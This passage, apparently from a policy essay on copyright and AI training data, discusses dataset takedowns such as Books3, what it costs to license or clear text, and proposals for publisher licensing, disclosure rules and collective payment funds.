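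The law on training is unsettled, but there is more agreement about how developers may obtain text. Piracy counted against Anthropic, evading download restrictions counted against Suno, and Szpunar would count evading a paywall against Google. A record of where each copy came from is therefore useful even to a developer who is confident that training itself is legal.

An open licence from the real owner settles most legal questions about acquiring text and training on it, but fewer about a model's output. Output that repeats a long passage from a CC BY article without naming its author may still breach the licence.

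### Datasets that disappear

Researchers can lose access to a dataset without anyone suing them. The best-known example is Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that made up about 12% of the Pile, the older corpus in the comparison by Kandpal and colleagues. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group, had the main public copy taken offline. In early 2025, after a copyright complaint, Hugging Face disabled access to a copy of MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems widely used to test models.

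Removing Books3 changes the corpus, so a model trained on the remainder cannot reproduce earlier results exactly. This affects Pythia, for instance, a family of models that EleutherAI trained on the Pile so that researchers could study how language models learn. To check whether a Pythia model memorised a passage, a researcher has to search its training text, which now requires an unofficial copy of the Pile. Using that copy carries legal risk, and a university may forbid it.

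The threat of complaints also makes developers more secretive. Baack, Biderman and colleagues observe that both companies and public-interest projects cite the risk of lawsuits as a reason to publish less about their training data. The developers who are most open about their sources are also the easiest to complain against, because a copyright owner can search a published corpus but has to guess at the contents of a private one.

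Openly licensed text is much safer in this respect, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable. That protection fails if whoever applied the licence had no right to do so, and one such source could force the developers of an otherwise sound corpus to issue a new version.

### What it costs to get permission

Nobody publishes a price list for clean text, so the table below gives a rough comparison. It assumes that staff cost $50 an hour and need half an hour to check a website or five minutes to check a research paper. It assumes that an average book has 300 pages and 100,000 words, or about 130,000 tokens. It also assumes that scanning costs ten cents a page, a rate the Internet Archive has charged libraries, and that a second-hand book costs $10.

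| Way of obtaining text | Cost per item | Cost per million tokens | Can the developer republish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking 1,000 large sites, as for the Common Pile | $25 a site | $1.70 | Yes |
| Checking a CC BY blog of 200,000 words | $25 | $96 | Yes |
| Scanning a public domain book | $30 | $230 | Yes |
| Buying and scanning a book in copyright | $40 | $310 | No |
| Checking the licence of one research paper | $4 | $580 | Yes |
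| Settling over a pirated book, as Anthropic did | $3,000 | $23,000 | No |
| Licensing a book for three years | $5,000 | $38,000 | No |

The first row includes the cost of all 1,000 sites but counts only the text that remained at the end, about 14.5 billion tokens. The last row uses the price HarperCollins offered in 2024 for some of its titles, half of which would go to the author.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the differences between them are much larger. Checking big websites is very cheap because one decision clears so much text. Checking a small blog costs over 50 times as much per token, and more still if many blogs fail the check, which explains why both the Common Pile and GPT-NL set a minimum size. Checking small blogs still costs less than half as much as scanning books, so a developer who is short of informal modern prose might find them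 worth the cost, particularly if a language model does the first round of checking.

Checking licences paper by paper is possible but slow. For the 6.3 million papers that the Common Pile took from peS2o, it would take about 525,000 hours and cost about $26 million. That is probably more than any research group that builds open corpora can spend on checking licences, but it is less than 2% of what Anthropic agreed to pay.

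The New York Public Library estimates that about 480,000 American books published before 1964 are in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyright. That is almost exactly the number of books in the Anthropic settlement. Scanning them all at $30 each would cost about $14 million, and an hour's research into the rights of each would cost another $24 million. This would produce about 62 billion tokens that anyone could share, equal to 14% of the cleaned Common Pile.

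The true cost could be higher, because staff would also have to research many books that turn out to be still in copyright. Machine transcription also lowers the value of the text. Levine and colleagues measured 70% efficiency for automatically cleaned transcriptions, which raises the effective price of a scanned token by around two fifths. But libraries have already scanned many old books, and for those titles the developer mainly needs access to the files.

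### Bought text is usually closed text

Developers turn to publishers for the recent news and professional writing that open sources lack. The prices are mostly secret, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, had an agreement with OpenAI that could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's services.

Smaller national projects have also made deals with publishers. GPT-NL's 25 billion unreleased Dutch tokens came from news publishers and other partners, and the developers of Soofi S, a German model, used a corpus from Genios, a commercial database of German newspapers and trade journals. These agreements suggest that a public project can get good text without OpenAI's budget, at least where local publishers see some benefit in a model of their own language.

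Publishers sell access to these archives and don't want them given away. As a result, outsiders can't check about two fifths of GPT-NL's Dutch text for errors, search it for test questions or train a second model on it to see whether the results hold.

Getting permission can therefore make a corpus less open. FineWeb consists mainly of pages whose owners never gave permission, yet anyone can download it and repeat an experiment. The publishers' text in GPT-NL was included with much clearer consent, but outside researchers cannot check what it contains. Only openly licensed text reliably provides both permission and access, which is a good reason to spend money on finding and digitising more of it.

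A developer could also pay for an open release instead of a private licence. A newspaper might refuse to release this year's articles but accept a modest sum to release ten-year-old ones under CC BY, since old news earns little. Every later developer could then use them too. No large project seems to have tried this, perhaps because a company that pays for text has little reason to share it with competitors.

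### Licensing markets and disclosure

Rights holders argue that the deals already signed prove a licensing market works. They say that if some developers can pay, the others can too, and that a developer who uses text without paying deprives its owner of a fee. This argument has legal weight in the United States because courts deciding fair use consider whether the use harms the market for the work. In the first *Ross* ruling, in 2025, the trial judge counted harm to the potential market for AI training data.

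Developers answer that the reasoning is circular. An owner loses a licence fee only if the developer needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this kind of harm on similar grounds. The existing deals show that a large publisher and a large AI company can agree on a price, but they are a poor guide to how anyone would pay the millions of people who own one site each.

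Rights holders also want developers to disclose what they trained on, because they can't negotiate or sue over copying they don't know about. The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let copyright owners demand training records from a developer they suspect of using their work. A California bill, AB 412, would require developers to document the copyrighted works in their training data and answer owners' requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the California bill in 2025 because it thought start-ups could not afford to comply and large companies would benefit from having fewer competitors.

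The burden on developers depends on what they must disclose. Listing web addresses costs almost nothing, because Common Crawl already records the address of every page. Listing copyright owners is much harder, because Common Crawl does not record who wrote a page and the page itself often doesn't include that information. Even a company with thousands of lawyers could not compile an accurate list for billions of pages. The critics therefore have a strong case against requiring developers to name copyright owners, but a much weaker one against requiring them to name websites.

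A duty to disclose training sources also affects legal risk unevenly. It would change little for projects such as the Common Pile, which already publish their sources. But a company that has trained on pirated books would be giving evidence to the people most likely to sue it, which is the purpose of the duty from the copyright owners' point of view.

### Who gains if licences become mandatory

If every developer had to buy licences, large publishers would probably gain most. They own big catalogues, employ people to negotiate and can supply clean files in bulk. Platforms that host other people's writing would gain too, if their terms let them license users' posts. How much money individual writers received would depend on what publishers or platforms chose to pass on.

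There are too many owners to make separate deals practical for most of the web. Longpre and colleagues found 10.1 million domains in all three of their corpora. Negotiating for an hour with the owner of each, at $50 an hour, would cost about $500 million before any payment to the owners. Developers would presumably deal with the largest few thousand sites and drop the rest, as the Common Pile's developers did when they checked licences by hand. They would first lose the small blogs and hobby sites that help models with everyday common sense.

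Large AI companies would dislike paying licence fees but might welcome the effect on competition. A fee of $100 million is a serious obstacle for a university or a start-up but tolerable for a company that already spends billions on computing. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written for the *Like Company* case, similarly argues that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals supply AI as a service, while creators' consent and revenue sharing remain unresolved.

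In 2026, Open Future proposed collective payment as another way to compensate the people whose work sustains AI. Developers would pay into a common fund and an organisation would share out the money, so no developer would have to find and negotiate with each owner. Collecting societies such as GEMA have long handled music this way. Under such a scheme, a small developer could use the same text as a large one, especially if the payment depended on revenue.

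The money would be difficult to share out. A fund of $1 billion a year, split equally, would give each of those 10.1 million domains about $99. Paying by quantity of text would reward people who fill websites with machine-written pages. Paying by influence on a model's answers would require a way to trace those answers to their sources, which researchers don't yet have. The fund could instead support journalism, libraries and other producers of reliable text, but many of the people whose work trained the models would get nothing directly.

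Collective payment also compensates owners without necessarily asking their permission. It would satisfy a novelist who objects to working for free, but not one who doesn't want a machine trained on her novels at any price. The second novelist would still need a right to refuse, and developers would have to remove her work if she refused.

Mandatory licences would make openly licensed text more valuable to developers, because it would be among the little text that remained free, but its authors would earn nothing from the change. Some might switch to paid licences, which would shrink the supply of openly licensed writing just as more developers came to depend on it. A collective fund could avoid this by paying for openly licensed text as well, even though its authors never asked for payment.
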